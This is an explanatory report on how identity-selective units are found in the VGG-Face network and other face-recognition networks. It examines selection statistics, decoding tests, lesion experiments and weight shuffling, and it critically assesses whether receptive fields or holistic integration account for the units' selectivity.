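# Identity-selective units in face-recognition networks: how they are found, and whether receptive fields or holistic integration explain them

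## What is an identity-selective unit, and what sort of network contains it?

A face-recognition network is a program that takes a photograph of a face and returns a guess about who it shows. It consists of many layers of simple arithmetic, each of which takes its inputs from the one before. Training adjusts the network's numerical settings, or weights, until the guesses are right. A unit is one artificial neuron in a layer, and the number it computes for a given image is its activation. Some units, called identity-selective units, have systematically different activations for different people. For example, a unit's activation might be high for nearly every photograph of one actor and low for most photographs of other people.

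In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) looked for identity-selective units in the network VGG-Face, using 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. They concluded that identity selectivity "could not be solely attributed to the receptive field", meaning the region of the image that can affect a unit. The rest of the explanation would then presumably lie in how the network combines what that region contains. Whether that is right depends on how the network works.

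### From photograph to name in VGG-Face

Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2015) introduced VGG-Face, named after their Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, in *Deep Face Recognition*. It has the same layout as VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) designed for recognising objects and described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. The 16 refers to the number of layers with weights, which are 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

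The input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input contains 150,528 numbers. A convolutional layer passes small filters over this input, each covering 3 × 3 positions. A filter multiplies the values under it by its weights, then adds up the products and a constant to produce one number. It then moves one pixel along and repeats the calculation with the same weights, producing a map of where its pattern occurs in the image. The first layer has 64 filters and so produces 64 maps, or channels. Filters in later layers work on the previous layer's maps instead of on pixels. Each filter spans all the channels, so a filter in the second layer has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights.

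After each of these sums, the network applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: f(x) = max(0, x). Without a step like this, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

The stack also contains five max-pooling steps. Each step divides every map into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each block, which halves the map's height and width. The remaining value shows that a pattern occurred somewhere in the block, but not where. After the fifth step, the maps have shrunk from 224 × 224 to 7 × 7, while the number of channels has grown to 512.

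| Layers | Map size | Channels | Units per layer | Map size after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1_1, Conv1_2 | 224 × 224 | 64 | 3,211,264 | 112 × 112 |
| Conv2_1, Conv2_2 | 112 × 112 | 128 | 1,605,632 | 56 × 56 |
| Conv3_1 to Conv3_3 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 | 28 × 28 |
| Conv4_1 to Conv4_3 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 | 14 × 14 |
| Conv5_1 to Conv5_3 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 | 7 × 7 |
| FC6 | none | none | 4,096 | none |
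| FC7 | none | none | 4,096 | none |
| FC8 | none | none | 2,622 | none |

In the table, each channel at each position counts as a separate unit. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, counted the same way in AlexNet, an older and shallower network, and got 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer. They counted units with the same filter separately, rather than as one unit in many places, because the units' preferences differed by position. This makes sense for faces, because if the photographs are all cropped alike, one position mostly gets eyes and another mostly gets chin.

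The last three layers are fully connected (hence FC), which means that every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer before. Each of the 4,096 units in FC6 has a separate weight for each of the 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 values that come out of the final pooling. This is expensive. Simonyan and Zisserman give 138 million parameters for the object version of the network, and about 103 million of them sit in this one step. FC7 does the same with the outputs of FC6. FC8 has one unit for each person in the training set, and a final operation called softmax turns its activations z into probabilities that sum to one:

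p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The person with the highest probability is the network's guess.

### Why training labels the output units and no others

Parkhi and colleagues trained VGG-Face on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people. For a photograph of person y, the training penalty is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to y. The penalty is near zero when p_y is near one and grows as p_y falls. An algorithm calculates how the penalty would change with each weight, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Simonyan and Zisserman trained the object-recognition version on 1.3 million images, repeating this step 370,000 times with batches of 256 images.

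For an output unit k, the rate at which the penalty changes with the unit's activation is simply

p_k − t_k

where t_k is 1 if the photograph shows person k and 0 if it shows anyone else. So every photograph of person 17 pushes output unit 17 up and the other 2,621 units down. Unit 17 stands for person 17 because the people who built the training set gave it that label.

Hidden units, which are those in every layer before FC8, have no such label. For an active unit j in FC7, the corresponding rate is Σ_k w_kj (p_k − t_k), where w_kj is the weight from unit j to output unit k. The sum includes every identity, so training moves the unit in whatever direction helps the outputs as a group. Swapping two FC7 units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, would not change what the network computes, whereas swapping two output units in the same way would make it label one person as another.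 If a hidden unit turns out to prefer one person, no label assigned it that preference, so the preference needs an explanation.

Wang and colleagues retrained the output layer, FC8, on their 50 celebrities to check that the network could tell them apart, which it did with 94.2% accuracy. They used the original version for the rest of their analyses. Only 23 of the 50 celebrities had been in its training set. The other 27 had no output unit of their own, so if an FC8 unit responded strongly to one of them, it was most likely because that celebrity resembled someone the network had been trained on.

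Hidden layers are also used in practice to recognise faces. Idiap's *VGG16*, a documentation page from a Swiss research institute, describes using the activations of FC7 as a template for a photograph. The software stores a person's template and compares it with the template of a new photograph, which works even for people who were not in the training set. On Labelled Faces in the Wild, a public benchmark for judging whether two photographs show the same person, Parkhi and colleagues reached 98.95% in 2015. Google's FaceNet, the best of the other systems in their comparison, scored 99.63% with about 77 times as many training images.

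### Selective for faces, selective for a person

An identity-selective unit responds differently to different people, whereas a face-selective unit responds more to faces than to other objects. A unit can have either property without the other.

Baek and colleagues found face-selective units in an untrained AlexNet with random weights. They showed the network faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object, and on average about 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to the faces. This test doesn't measure whether a unit distinguishes between people, so a unit that responded equally strongly to every face would pass.

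Their result is now in dispute. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, found face-selective units in 36 trained networks but none in 20 untrained ones, using a much stricter threshold. With a looser threshold, they found some units in untrained networks, but the units' preference for faces did not hold consistently on new images. Baek and colleagues had reported that their units' preference did carry over to new faces, so the threshold probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. It seems settled that a network can become face-selective without being trained on names. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* reports face-selective units in networks that learned from general photographs without labels.

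Units in the early layers of VGG-Face can be identity-selective without being face-selective. Wang and colleagues called a unit identity-selective if its average activation differed between the 50 people by more than expected by chance (one-way analysis of variance), and they found such units in every layer, including the first. A first-layer filter covers nine pixels, too few to contain anything like a face. Wang and colleagues suggest that simple properties such as contrast, wrinkles or colourful make-up are enough to separate the celebrities at that stage. A unit that tracks contrast would pass the test if one actor's photographs happened to have more contrast than another's, but it would respond just as well to high-contrast images of things other than faces.

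Dipani and Ratan Murty object that the definition of "face-selective" is so loose that units with very different response profiles meet it. A unit that responds only to faces qualifies, and so does one that responds to everything but slightly more to faces. I think the same objection applies to "identity-selective".

In brains, the same cell can have the two properties at different moments. Shi, Bi and colleagues (*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, 2026) recorded from face-selective cells in macaque monkeys while the animals looked at about 1,500 faces and 1,400 objects. At first the cells encoded faces the same way as objects, with a code suited to detecting faces. About 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the code changed over less than 20 milliseconds, and the cells became sensitive to features that distinguish one face from another. Units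 in VGG-Face can't switch codes this way, because each takes only one value per image.

### Region or combination?

Suppose a hidden unit responds strongly to one actress and weakly to the other 49 people. One possible explanation is the region of the face that the unit gets its input from. That region may be the area around the eyes, and hers may be unusual. If so, the growth of the region from layer to layer should account for much of the selectivity, because a unit that gets input from more of the face has more information to distinguish people. The other possible explanation is how the unit combines its input. For example, her eyes may affect its response only when her mouth is below them.

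The literature uses "receptive field" in two senses. The first is a region of the image. Simonyan and Zisserman use the term this way for the 3 × 3 window of a filter and for the larger windows that result from stacking filters. The second is a region of a feature space, a kind of map where each picture is a point and pictures that look alike lie close together. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* (Cao, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons whose receptive fields each cover roughly 2% to 10% of such a space, and the abstract of *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (2025) uses "coding regions" and "receptive fields" as synonyms. Wang and colleagues use both senses in one paper. Their filters have a receptive field of 3 × 3 pixels, but they also write that the receptive fields of certain units grow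 in later layers, and their evidence is the number of people each unit responds to.

In this report, "receptive field" means a region of the image, and "coding region" means a region of a feature space. The two can vary independently. For example, a unit in FC7 can draw on the entire photograph and still respond to only one person. Such a unit has a very large receptive field and a very small coding region.

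Holistic integration, the second explanation, means combining the parts of a face so that the effect of one part on the response depends on the others. A unit that adds 2 for the actress's eyes and 2 for her mouth gives 4 for her whole face, 2 for her eyes with someone else's mouth, and 0 for a stranger. This unit draws on the whole face and responds most strongly to her, but it does not integrate holistically, because her eyes add 2 whatever the mouth. If the unit also subtracts 3 from the sum and applies ReLU, her whole face gives 1, and either part without the other gives 0. The unit now integrates holistically, because her eyes raise the response by 1 when the mouth is hers and do not raise it when the mouth is someone else's.

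A subtraction and a ReLU are enough to produce integration, and VGG-Face contains many of both. Some integration is therefore almost certain in such a network, so it is more useful to ask how much there is and whether it resembles what people do. Receptive fields and holistic integration are also not mutually exclusive explanations, because a unit can combine the eyes and mouth only if both lie within its receptive field.

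In people, holistic perception is observed in behaviour. Shi and colleagues note that humans are best at telling face parts apart when the parts appear within a whole, upright face. Turning a face upside down makes it harder to recognise (the inversion effect), and the top half of a face looks different when it is joined to another person's bottom half, though less so if the halves are misaligned (the composite effect). One proposal is that the brain first detects whether a face is present and processes the details only if it is. All of this describes whole observers, whereas the definition above applies to a single unit. A person could perceive faces holistically even if no individual neuron did much to combine the parts.

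## How are identity-selective units found?

Wang and colleagues identified identity-selective units in two steps. They first looked for units whose activation differed between people, then checked which people each of those units responded to unusually strongly. Each step used simple statistics with a fixed, fairly lenient threshold.

### From 500 photographs to a list of units

The photographs came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures. There are ten photographs of each of 50 people, who include men and women of several races. Most show the face from the front with a neutral expression. Wang and colleagues recorded every unit's activation for each photograph, so each unit had 500 activations in 50 groups of ten.

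A unit's activation varies among the ten photographs of one person, because the lighting, pose and hair vary. That scatter alone makes the 50 averages differ a little, even for a unit whose activation has nothing to do with who is in the picture. One-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) compares the actual differences between the averages with those that scatter would produce. Write x_ij for the activation to photograph j of person i, m_i for the average over person i's photographs, and m for the average over all 500. With k = 50 people and n = 10 photographs of each, the test calculates

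F = [ n Σ_i (m_i − m)² / (k − 1) ] / [ Σ_i Σ_j (x_ij − m_i)² / (k(n − 1)) ]

The denominator of F is the variance within people. The numerator is the variance of the averages, multiplied by ten because an average of ten numbers has a tenth of the variance of a single number. If identity makes no difference, both estimate the same quantity and F is close to 1. Wang and colleagues counted a unit as identity-selective if an F that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (P < 0.01).

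A large F shows that a unit responds differently to some people, but not which people. So Wang and colleagues compared each identity-selective unit's responses across the 50 people and marked those for whom the response was two standard deviations above the mean. They say the unit "encodes" these people. A unit that encodes one person is a single-identity unit, and a unit that encodes two or more is a multiple-identity unit. Some units encode nobody but still count as identity-selective because they passed the ANOVA.

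Wang and colleagues got similar results when they left the 23 people out of the network's training set, so training the network to label those people is not the only reason it has units selective for them.

### How the shares change with depth

The share of units that pass the ANOVA is high in the early layers and even higher in the later ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to the later layers being closer to the output. *Face identity selectivity in the deep neural network and human brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, mentioned only the increase towards the output.

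Multiple-identity units become more common relative to single-identity units in the later layers. The average and maximum number of people each multiple-identity unit encodes also increase. Some of the 50 celebrities are encoded by more units than others.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues showed the same 500 photographs to eight epilepsy patients with electrodes in the amygdala and hippocampus, and recorded 667 neurons. By the same two rules, 76 neurons (11.4%) were identity-selective. From the fourth pooling step onwards, VGG-Face had a significantly larger share of single-identity units than the patients had of single-identity neurons. It had a larger share of multiple-identity units only in FC6, FC7 and FC8, and a significantly smaller share in every other layer. Since at most 11.4% of the patients' neurons were multiple-identity, multiple-identity units must make up less than 11.4%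 of every convolutional layer. Wang and colleagues expected few of them there because photographs of the same person do not yet cluster together at that stage.

The comparison is somewhat biased against neurons because a neuron's response to the same photograph varies from one showing to the next, whereas a VGG-Face unit returns the same value every time. Each patient saw each photograph only once, apart from repeats that the task required. The extra variation increases the denominator of F, so a neuron needs a stronger preference than a unit to pass the same test. Noise may therefore account for part of the difference in shares.

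Wang and colleagues also checked whether the people that a multiple-identity unit encodes resemble one another. They built a feature space from each layer's activations and looked for units whose encoded people lie close together in it. These made up 24.9% of the multiple-identity units in FC6 and 36.5% in FC7, and they plausibly respond to visual features that those people share. Most multiple-identity units encode people who are scattered around the space. These units are harder to interpret, and the second threshold could have produced some of them by chance.

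### What the thresholds let through

With 50 people and 500 photographs, F has 49 degrees of freedom (independent differences) in its numerator and 450 in its denominator, so the 1% threshold is about F = 1.58. To see how strong a preference this requires, suppose a unit's activations to photographs of the same person have a standard deviation of 1. If identity made no difference, the 50 people's average activations would have a standard deviation of about 0.32 (one divided by the square root of ten, the number of photographs per person). To pass the test, they need a standard deviation of about 0.40.

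The share of a unit's variance that identity accounts for is

η² = 49F / (49F + 450)

which is 14.7% at the threshold. But scatter makes the averages differ too, and so identity would appear to account for 49/499, or 9.8%, even in a unit that ignored it completely. With a correction for this, the figure at the threshold is only about 5%. The other 95% of the variance lies between photographs of the same person.

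The 1% threshold also lets some units pass by chance. If identity had no effect on any unit, about 32,000 of the 3.2 million units in Conv1_1 would still pass, as would about 41 of the 4,096 in FC7. Wang and colleagues correct their comparisons across layers but report no correction for the number of units they tested. Chance should explain only a small part of their results, because it would account for about 1% of a layer on average, and much larger shares passed. The number that pass by chance in Conv1_1 could still be well above or below 32,000, because neighbouring units in an early layer apply the same filter to overlapping pixels and so tend to pass or fail together.

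Weak units are the more serious problem. The second threshold does not reliably remove them because it compares a unit's 50 responses only with one another, so it works the same way whether the responses are far apart or nearly equal. If the responses follow a normal distribution, each has a 2.3% chance of lying more than two standard deviations above the mean, so on average about one of the 50 will. Roughly 70% of such units would therefore count as encoding at least one person, even though none of their responses is unusual for a normal distribution.

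Activations after a ReLU are also lopsided, with many zeros and a few high values, which raises the number of averages above the threshold. If single activations followed a similarly lopsided exponential distribution, we would expect nearly two of the 50 averages to exceed it. A unit could then be classified as a multiple-identity unit because of the shape of its distribution.

Suppose a unit only just passes the ANOVA, and its average activation for one actress is exactly two standard deviations above the mean across all 50 people. Her average is then about 0.8 within-person standard deviations above the overall average. Much of that difference is due to chance, because the same photographs are used both to identify the unit's preference and to measure it. On new photographs of her, the expected difference is only about 0.3. A new photograph of her would produce a higher activation than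 a photograph of one of the other 49 people about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a unit with no preference. This still counts as a single-identity unit under the definition. So does a unit that responds to her and gives zero for everyone else, although her average would then be 6.9 standard deviations above the mean.

The second threshold also excludes some units that most people would call selective. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a fifth of any set of numbers can lie two or more standard deviations above the mean, so a unit can encode at most ten of the 50 people. If a unit responded equally strongly to 11 people and not at all to the other 39, each of the 11 would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the unit would encode nobody. This complicates the finding that multiple-identity units encode more people in later layers, because the count is capped at ten and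 the broadest units are not counted at all. The threshold also applies only to high responses, so a unit that is active for 49 people and inactive for the fiftieth does not encode the fiftieth, even though it distinguishes that person from the rest.

An untrained network would help to show how much of the selectivity comes from the photographs. Wang and colleagues left open whether identity-selective units arise without training. The control is easy to build, because a protocol on Bio-protocol describes an untrained VGG-Face with the same structure as the trained one and random weights. Many of its units would probably pass the ANOVA too, since random filters still respond to brightness and colour. The useful measure would be how many more units in each layer pass in the trained network than in the untrained one.

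### One person against everyone else

An older method measures how well a single unit can pick out a single person. In *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, Sun, Wang and Tang applied it to DeepID2+, a face-recognition network they presented in 2015. DeepID2+ is smaller than VGG-Face, with four convolutional layers and 512 units in its top hidden layer. They trained it on about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people and tested it on Labelled Faces in the Wild, using only people absent from the training set.

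For each person, Sun and colleagues tried to separate that person's photographs from everybody else's using one activation from the top hidden layer. They scored the result by cross-validation, so the photographs that set the dividing line were not the ones that tested it. Because almost all the photographs show other people, a unit could get a high score just by rejecting everything. To prevent this, they gave the two groups equal weight:

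balanced accuracy = (share of the person's photographs accepted + share of other photographs rejected) / 2

Guessing gives 50%. For some people, the best single unit reached about 97%.

A balanced accuracy of 97% requires much stronger selectivity than the ANOVA does. If the activations are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, the unit's average activation for that person is about 3.8 standard deviations from its average for everyone else. The weak unit in the example above, at about 0.3 standard deviations, would score 56%. But 97% is the score of the best unit for the people who are easiest to separate, so it can't be used to estimate the score for a typical unit or a typical person.

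Sun and colleagues ran the same test on local binary patterns, a hand-designed description of image texture, and most of those features scored close to 50%. If lighting or picture quality had made certain people easy to separate, these texture features should have scored well too. The selectivity in DeepID2+ therefore seems to come from what the network learned.

Sun and colleagues also found that a unit's low activation can identify a person. They ranked the units by average activation for one person, calling those at the top, which were strongly active for that person, "excited" and those at the bottom, which were active less often for that person than for others, "inhibited". Units at both ends separated the person from everyone else well, while those in the middle did so poorly. One unit might be excited by photographs of George Bush and inhibited by those of Colin Powell. Under the rule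 of Wang and colleagues, such a unit could encode Bush but never Powell, so their counts leave out the inhibition that Sun and colleagues would also treat as selectivity.

Even the excited units in DeepID2+ are far from exclusive to one person. On average, a unit in the top hidden layer was active for 26,565 of 46,594 photographs, or 57%. A unit that is active for every picture of Bush is therefore probably active for many pictures of other people, but its activation is higher and more consistent for Bush.

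Balanced accuracy makes this easy to overlook. Imagine a collection of 10,000 photographs, 20 of which show a certain person, and a unit that accepts 97% of that person's pictures and rejects 97% of the rest. It accepts about 19 of the 20, but also about 299 pictures of other people. Only 6% of the accepted photographs show the right person. This last figure is the unit's precision:

precision = correct acceptances / all acceptances

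Of these standards, precision comes closest to the everyday idea of a unit "for" someone and is the hardest to meet. It also depends on how many other people are in the collection, so the same unit would look far more precise with 50 celebrities than with 5,000.

### How much the choice of measure matters

The choice of selectivity measure can change the results considerably. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) compared four measures of face selectivity in a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. Each measure can also be used to compare one person with other people.

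The simplest is an index based on average responses. If a is the average response to faces and b the average response to other things, the index is usually

(a − b) / (a + b)

A unit that responds twice as strongly to faces scores about 0.33, and Lado and Dobs set the threshold at 0.3. The index takes no account of scatter, so a unit with erratic responses can pass. The second measure, d′ ("d-prime"), divides the difference between the averages by the typical standard deviation within the two groups:

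d′ = (a − b) / √((s_a² + s_b²) / 2)

The threshold for d′ was 0.65. The other two measures were significance tests. One was a Wilcoxon test, which compared the ranks of the responses (P < 0.001). The other compared faces with each kind of object separately and required a significant difference in every comparison.

Up to 20% of the units in a layer counted as face-selective by the index, but no more than 3% did by any of the other three measures. The trend across layers also depended on the measure, and only the index showed a clear increase in face selectivity with depth. If the same is true of identity selectivity, the layer-by-layer pattern that Wang and colleagues found could look different under another definition. The ANOVA alone can't show whether it would, because units with weak preferences can pass the P < 0.01 threshold as well as units with strong ones.

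When Lado and Dobs combined all the positions of a channel into one value, the order of the measures changed, and d′ selected the most channels, up to 35%. They also ranked the channels by how much removing each one hurt the network's performance. No measure reproduced that ranking well, and the index came closest, with an absolute correlation of only 0.29. But when they trained classifiers to identify people from 96 channels chosen by each measure, accuracy was about the same for all four. Quite different selections of channels therefore appear able to carry similar amounts of information about identity, so a classifier's success is weak evidence that the measure picked the right ones.

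For identity, d′ measures how large a unit's preference is, and it is easy to calculate on photographs that were not used to select the unit. The weak single-identity unit described earlier shows why testing on new photographs is important. Its d′ for the actress is about 0.8 on the ten photographs used to find its preference, which would pass Lado and Dobs's threshold. On new photographs, we would expect its d′ to fall to about 0.3, which would not pass. Wang and colleagues did test their units on new faces, but only as groups, so the strength of any one unit's preference is unknown.

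### Searching for features instead of units

All of these methods sort the network's own units. Since about 2025, some researchers have instead used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that translate another network's activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. The aim is for each feature to correspond to a single recognisable property more often than a unit does.

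Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, trained sparse autoencoders on the templates of four face-recognition networks, using about 17 million templates. To find the feature for a concept such as "wearing a baseball hat", they had a model trained on images and text score a large set of photographs, and took the ones that matched the description best and worst. They then calculated how often each feature was active in the two groups, r⁺ and r⁻, and ranked the features by

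S = r⁺ − r⁻

S is closely related to the score for DeepID2+. If "active" counts as acceptance, balanced accuracy is (1 + S)/2, so a balanced accuracy of 97% corresponds to S = 0.94.

After the ranking, Todorov and colleagues took the photographs that activated each feature most strongly and counted how many showed the concept. They discarded the feature if too few did. This is a form of precision, and it would exclude many of the units that pass the ANOVA. Only about one of the ten photographs that most strongly activate the weak single-identity unit would show the actress, compared with all ten for a unit that responded only to her.

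As a last check, they added a feature to a person's template, reconstructed a face from the result, and measured whether the concept had become more visible. To avoid circularity, they measured this with a different set of text descriptions from the one used to select the feature. This intervention shows what a feature contributes to the template, whereas an ANOVA can show only that activation varies with identity. FaceMINT, an earlier system, also used sparse features and interventions on face-recognition networks, but it relied largely on people looking through photographs to work out what each feature meant.

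The features in SCOUT represent attributes such as hats, beards and eye colour, not named people. Todorov and colleagues could edit these features with almost no effect on whether the template matched the right person. So a template contains information, such as whether someone is wearing a hat, that is barely needed to tell people apart. As with contrast, a unit that responds to hats could pass the ANOVA and count as encoding a celebrity who wears one in most of his ten photographs.

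The same search could in principle be applied to individual people, with photographs of one person as the first group and photographs of others as the second. It would need more pictures than Wang and colleagues used. With ten photographs per person, r⁺ can change only in steps of 0.1, so a single unusual picture could move a feature up or down the ranking.

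## Do these units recognise new faces, and does the network depend on them?

Passing the ANOVA doesn't show that a unit helps to tell new people apart, or that the network needs the unit to recognise anyone. Wang and colleagues then tested the units on new faces, and switched units off to see what the network could still do.

### Reading identity from a group of units

To find out how much a group of units reveals about identity, Wang and colleagues used a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Its input for each photograph was the activations of the group, for example all the identity-selective units in one layer. Their version measures the similarity of two photographs x and y as

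K(x, y) = exp(−γ Σ_i (x_i − y_i)²)

where x_i and y_i are the activations of unit i and γ is a constant. K is 1 if every unit responds identically to both photographs, and it falls towards zero as the activations diverge.

They divided the photographs at random into five parts, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had been the test set once. The classifier therefore learned from about eight photographs of each person and had to name the person in the other two. Guessing would be right 2% of the time.

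On the original photographs, accuracy rose with depth and levelled off at the last convolutional layer. Nearly all of this accuracy came from the identity-selective units, and the non-selective units could not identify people on their own. In the early layers, the identity-selective units were more accurate alone than combined with the rest of their layer. This may be because the formula for K counts every unit equally, so units unrelated to identity only add noise.

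Wang and colleagues then kept the same units and changed the pictures.

| Pictures | Accuracy of the identity-selective units |
|---|---|
| 500 photographs of 50 other celebrities | Similar to the original photographs |
| Original photographs in four cartoon styles | Lower, with a similar pattern across layers |
| Original photographs as two-tone "Mooney" images | Lower |
| 500 caricatures of 50 celebrities | Lower, and no success in early layers |
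| Original photographs upside down | Lower |
| 500 pictures of 50 kinds of object | Barely any success |

The non-selective units failed on every set. Units selected using people of one race also distinguished people of other races, and units selected using one gender distinguished people of the other.

The new celebrities were not used to select the units, but some may have been in the network's training set, as 23 of the first 50 were. The classifier must also have been retrained on the new photographs, because it had to learn 50 new names. It seems to have been retrained on the cartoons too. If so, the cartoon test shows that the units still group a person's pictures together after the change of style, but not that a classifier trained on photographs would recognise the cartoons.

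The caricatures are probably the hardest of the face tests. A cartoon filter keeps a photograph's layout and much of its light and shade, so a unit that tracks contrast may still separate people. Caricatures of one person share much less of this. That would explain why the early layers could handle the cartoons but not the caricatures, and it supports the suggestion that early units separate people by simple image properties.

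The identity-selective units failed on objects, but so did all the units together. A VGG network trained on objects could sort the same pictures, so the pictures were not the problem. Training on faces alone seems to have left VGG-Face with little that is useful for objects. Networks trained on objects, however, can learn to identify faces when only their last layer is retrained, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*.

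### How much of this the selection guarantees

On the original photographs, the contrast between selective and non-selective units is partly circular. Wang and colleagues labelled a unit non-selective if its activations did not differ enough between people in these 500 photographs, then used the same photographs to show that such units do not distinguish people. Cross-validation doesn't solve this problem, because the ANOVA used to choose the units included all 500 photographs, even those held out from the classifier for testing.

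A unit whose activations are pure noise has a 1% chance of passing the ANOVA, which happens when photographs of the same person get similar activations by chance. By a rough calculation, across many noise units that pass, the correlation between two photographs of one person would be about 0.06 instead of zero. With 1,000 independent units of this kind, a classifier that matches each test photograph to the most similar person would be right more than 90% of the time on the photographs used to select the units, but only 2% of the time on new ones. High accuracy on the original photographs is therefore weak evidence that the selective units carry information about identity.

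The failure of the non-selective units is harder to dismiss as circular, because units that are individually non-selective could still identify faces as a group. If identity accounts for 3% of a unit's variance, its F will average about 1.3, so it will usually fall below the threshold of 1.58 and count as non-selective. But 10,000 independent units like this could together identify nearly everyone.

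The results for new celebrities are the best answer to the circularity objection. The identity-selective units still distinguished these celebrities and the non-selective units still did not, although none of the celebrities' photographs had been used to select the units. Units that had passed the selection by chance would not help to distinguish new faces, so the difference between the two groups is real.

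However, it does not extend to the preferences of single units. A unit that seems to prefer one actress might help to distinguish 50 strangers because it responds to eye shape, whether or not it prefers her in new photographs. To check whether preferences hold in new photographs, one could select units using half of each person's photographs and measure the units' preferences on the other half.

Studies of category selectivity already test units on different images from those used to select them. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, selected units for faces, bodies, scenes and words with one set of images and tested them on 400 others. In a trained network, the units kept their preferences on the new images. In an untrained one, 14.6% of the units in one layer passed the selection, but their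 preferences did not carry over.

The non-selective units may also have failed simply because many of them do not respond to faces. Activation maps showed the identity-selective units responding to the eyes, nose and mouth. Many of the others may cover background, or ReLU may set them to zero for nearly every face, so they would carry no information about any identity, old or new. The finding of Wang and colleagues would still be correct, but it would be less surprising, since it would mean that the units that respond to faces are the ones that distinguish them.

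Most layers have unequal numbers of selective and non-selective units, and a classifier can do better simply because it has more units. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of each from every layer and got similar results, which rules out group size as the explanation. The comparison on the original photographs is still circular, because the units come from the same selection. The two groups may also still differ in how active they are, because an inactive unit counts the same as a highly active one.

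### Switching units off

A classifier can find information in units that the network hardly uses. To test whether the network depends on its identity-selective units, Wang and colleagues set some activations to zero, or "lesioned" the network, by analogy with brain damage.

They first removed units at random after every convolutional layer. Removing 10% caused a small drop in accuracy, mainly in the later layers. At 30% to 50%, the early layers still performed about as well as before, but the later ones were significantly worse. At 70% to 90%, the network could no longer distinguish people.

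The damage grows quickly because it accumulates across layers. If each of the 13 convolutional layers loses 10% of its units, a chain of 13 units, one from each layer, has a 25% chance of surviving intact (0.9 to the power of 13). If each layer loses 30%, the chance is about 1%. The network has an enormous number of such chains, so it does not lose information at the same rate, but removing 30% of every layer is still a severe lesion. The surviving units also receive weaker input than they did during training, which could itself reduce accuracy.

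Damage to a single layer had much less effect. Wang and colleagues found that removing 30% of the units from one layer impaired later layers only if that layer was the first. They attribute this to the network's "great plasticity", but they did not retrain the network, so it could not adapt. Redundancy is a better explanation, namely that enough other units carry similar information.

They then targeted the units that encode particular people:

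- Removing all the single-identity units did about as much damage as removing 10% of all units at random.
- Removing all the multiple-identity units did less, and performance stayed close to that of the intact network.
- Removing both did about as much damage as removing 30% at random.

Wang and colleagues conclude that identity-selective units are critical to recognition, and that multiple-identity units are less important than single-identity ones. The support for both conclusions depends on how many units each lesion removed, because removing many units of any kind impairs recognition. A targeted lesion is therefore informative only when compared with a random lesion of the same size.

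Two recent studies of models that process both images and text got different results from this control. In *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), removing the neurons that scored highest for a task did much more damage than removing the same number at random. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), disturbing units picked out by a localising test reproduced the overall pattern of naming errors in people with aphasia, a language disorder, but disturbing the same number of random units reproduced it equally well.

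For VGG-Face, the comparison requires the share of single-identity and multiple-identity units in each convolutional layer, which Wang and colleagues plot but do not state in the text. If single-identity units make up less than 10% of the units in the convolutional layers, removing them did more damage than a random lesion of the same size, which would suggest that they are especially important. If their share is above 10%, removing them did less damage than a random lesion, and they would be less important than the average unit. In the 2021 version, the axis of the chart showing these units runs to 60%, so their share is probably above 10% in at least some layers. The same reasoning applies to the combined lesion, with a threshold of 30%.

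Another possible reason that removing multiple-identity units did little damage is that few of them may have been removed. They are fairly rare in the convolutional layers and most common in the fully connected layers, which the random lesions excluded. If the targeted lesions also excluded the fully connected layers, they removed few multiple-identity units, and one would expect little damage however important each unit was.

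A fair control would remove as many random units from each layer as the targeted lesion does, and repeat this many times. The random units should also be about as active as the targeted ones, since setting a silent unit to zero changes nothing. Wang and colleagues have published the data behind their charts, so at least the shares are available.

They report accuracy layer by layer, as in the earlier tests, which suggests that they trained a new classifier on the damaged network's activations. Such a test shows how much identity information survived the damage, but not whether the network's own output layer, with its original weights, could still use that information to name people.

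### Shuffling the weights

Wang and colleagues also left all the units in place and rearranged the weights between them. In the kernel-wise shuffle, they randomly reordered the nine weights in a 3 × 3 kernel, the part of a filter that reads one channel. In the layer-wise shuffle, they pooled all the weights in a layer and built new kernels from them. With either method, accuracy fell as they shuffled more, until the network could no longer distinguish people.

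The kernel-wise shuffle is the more informative of the two because it changes less. Each kernel keeps the same nine values, and therefore the same sum, and is still applied to the same input channel. Only the positions of these values within the 3 × 3 window change. Recognition thus depends on the spatial arrangement of the weights, not just on their values and channels.

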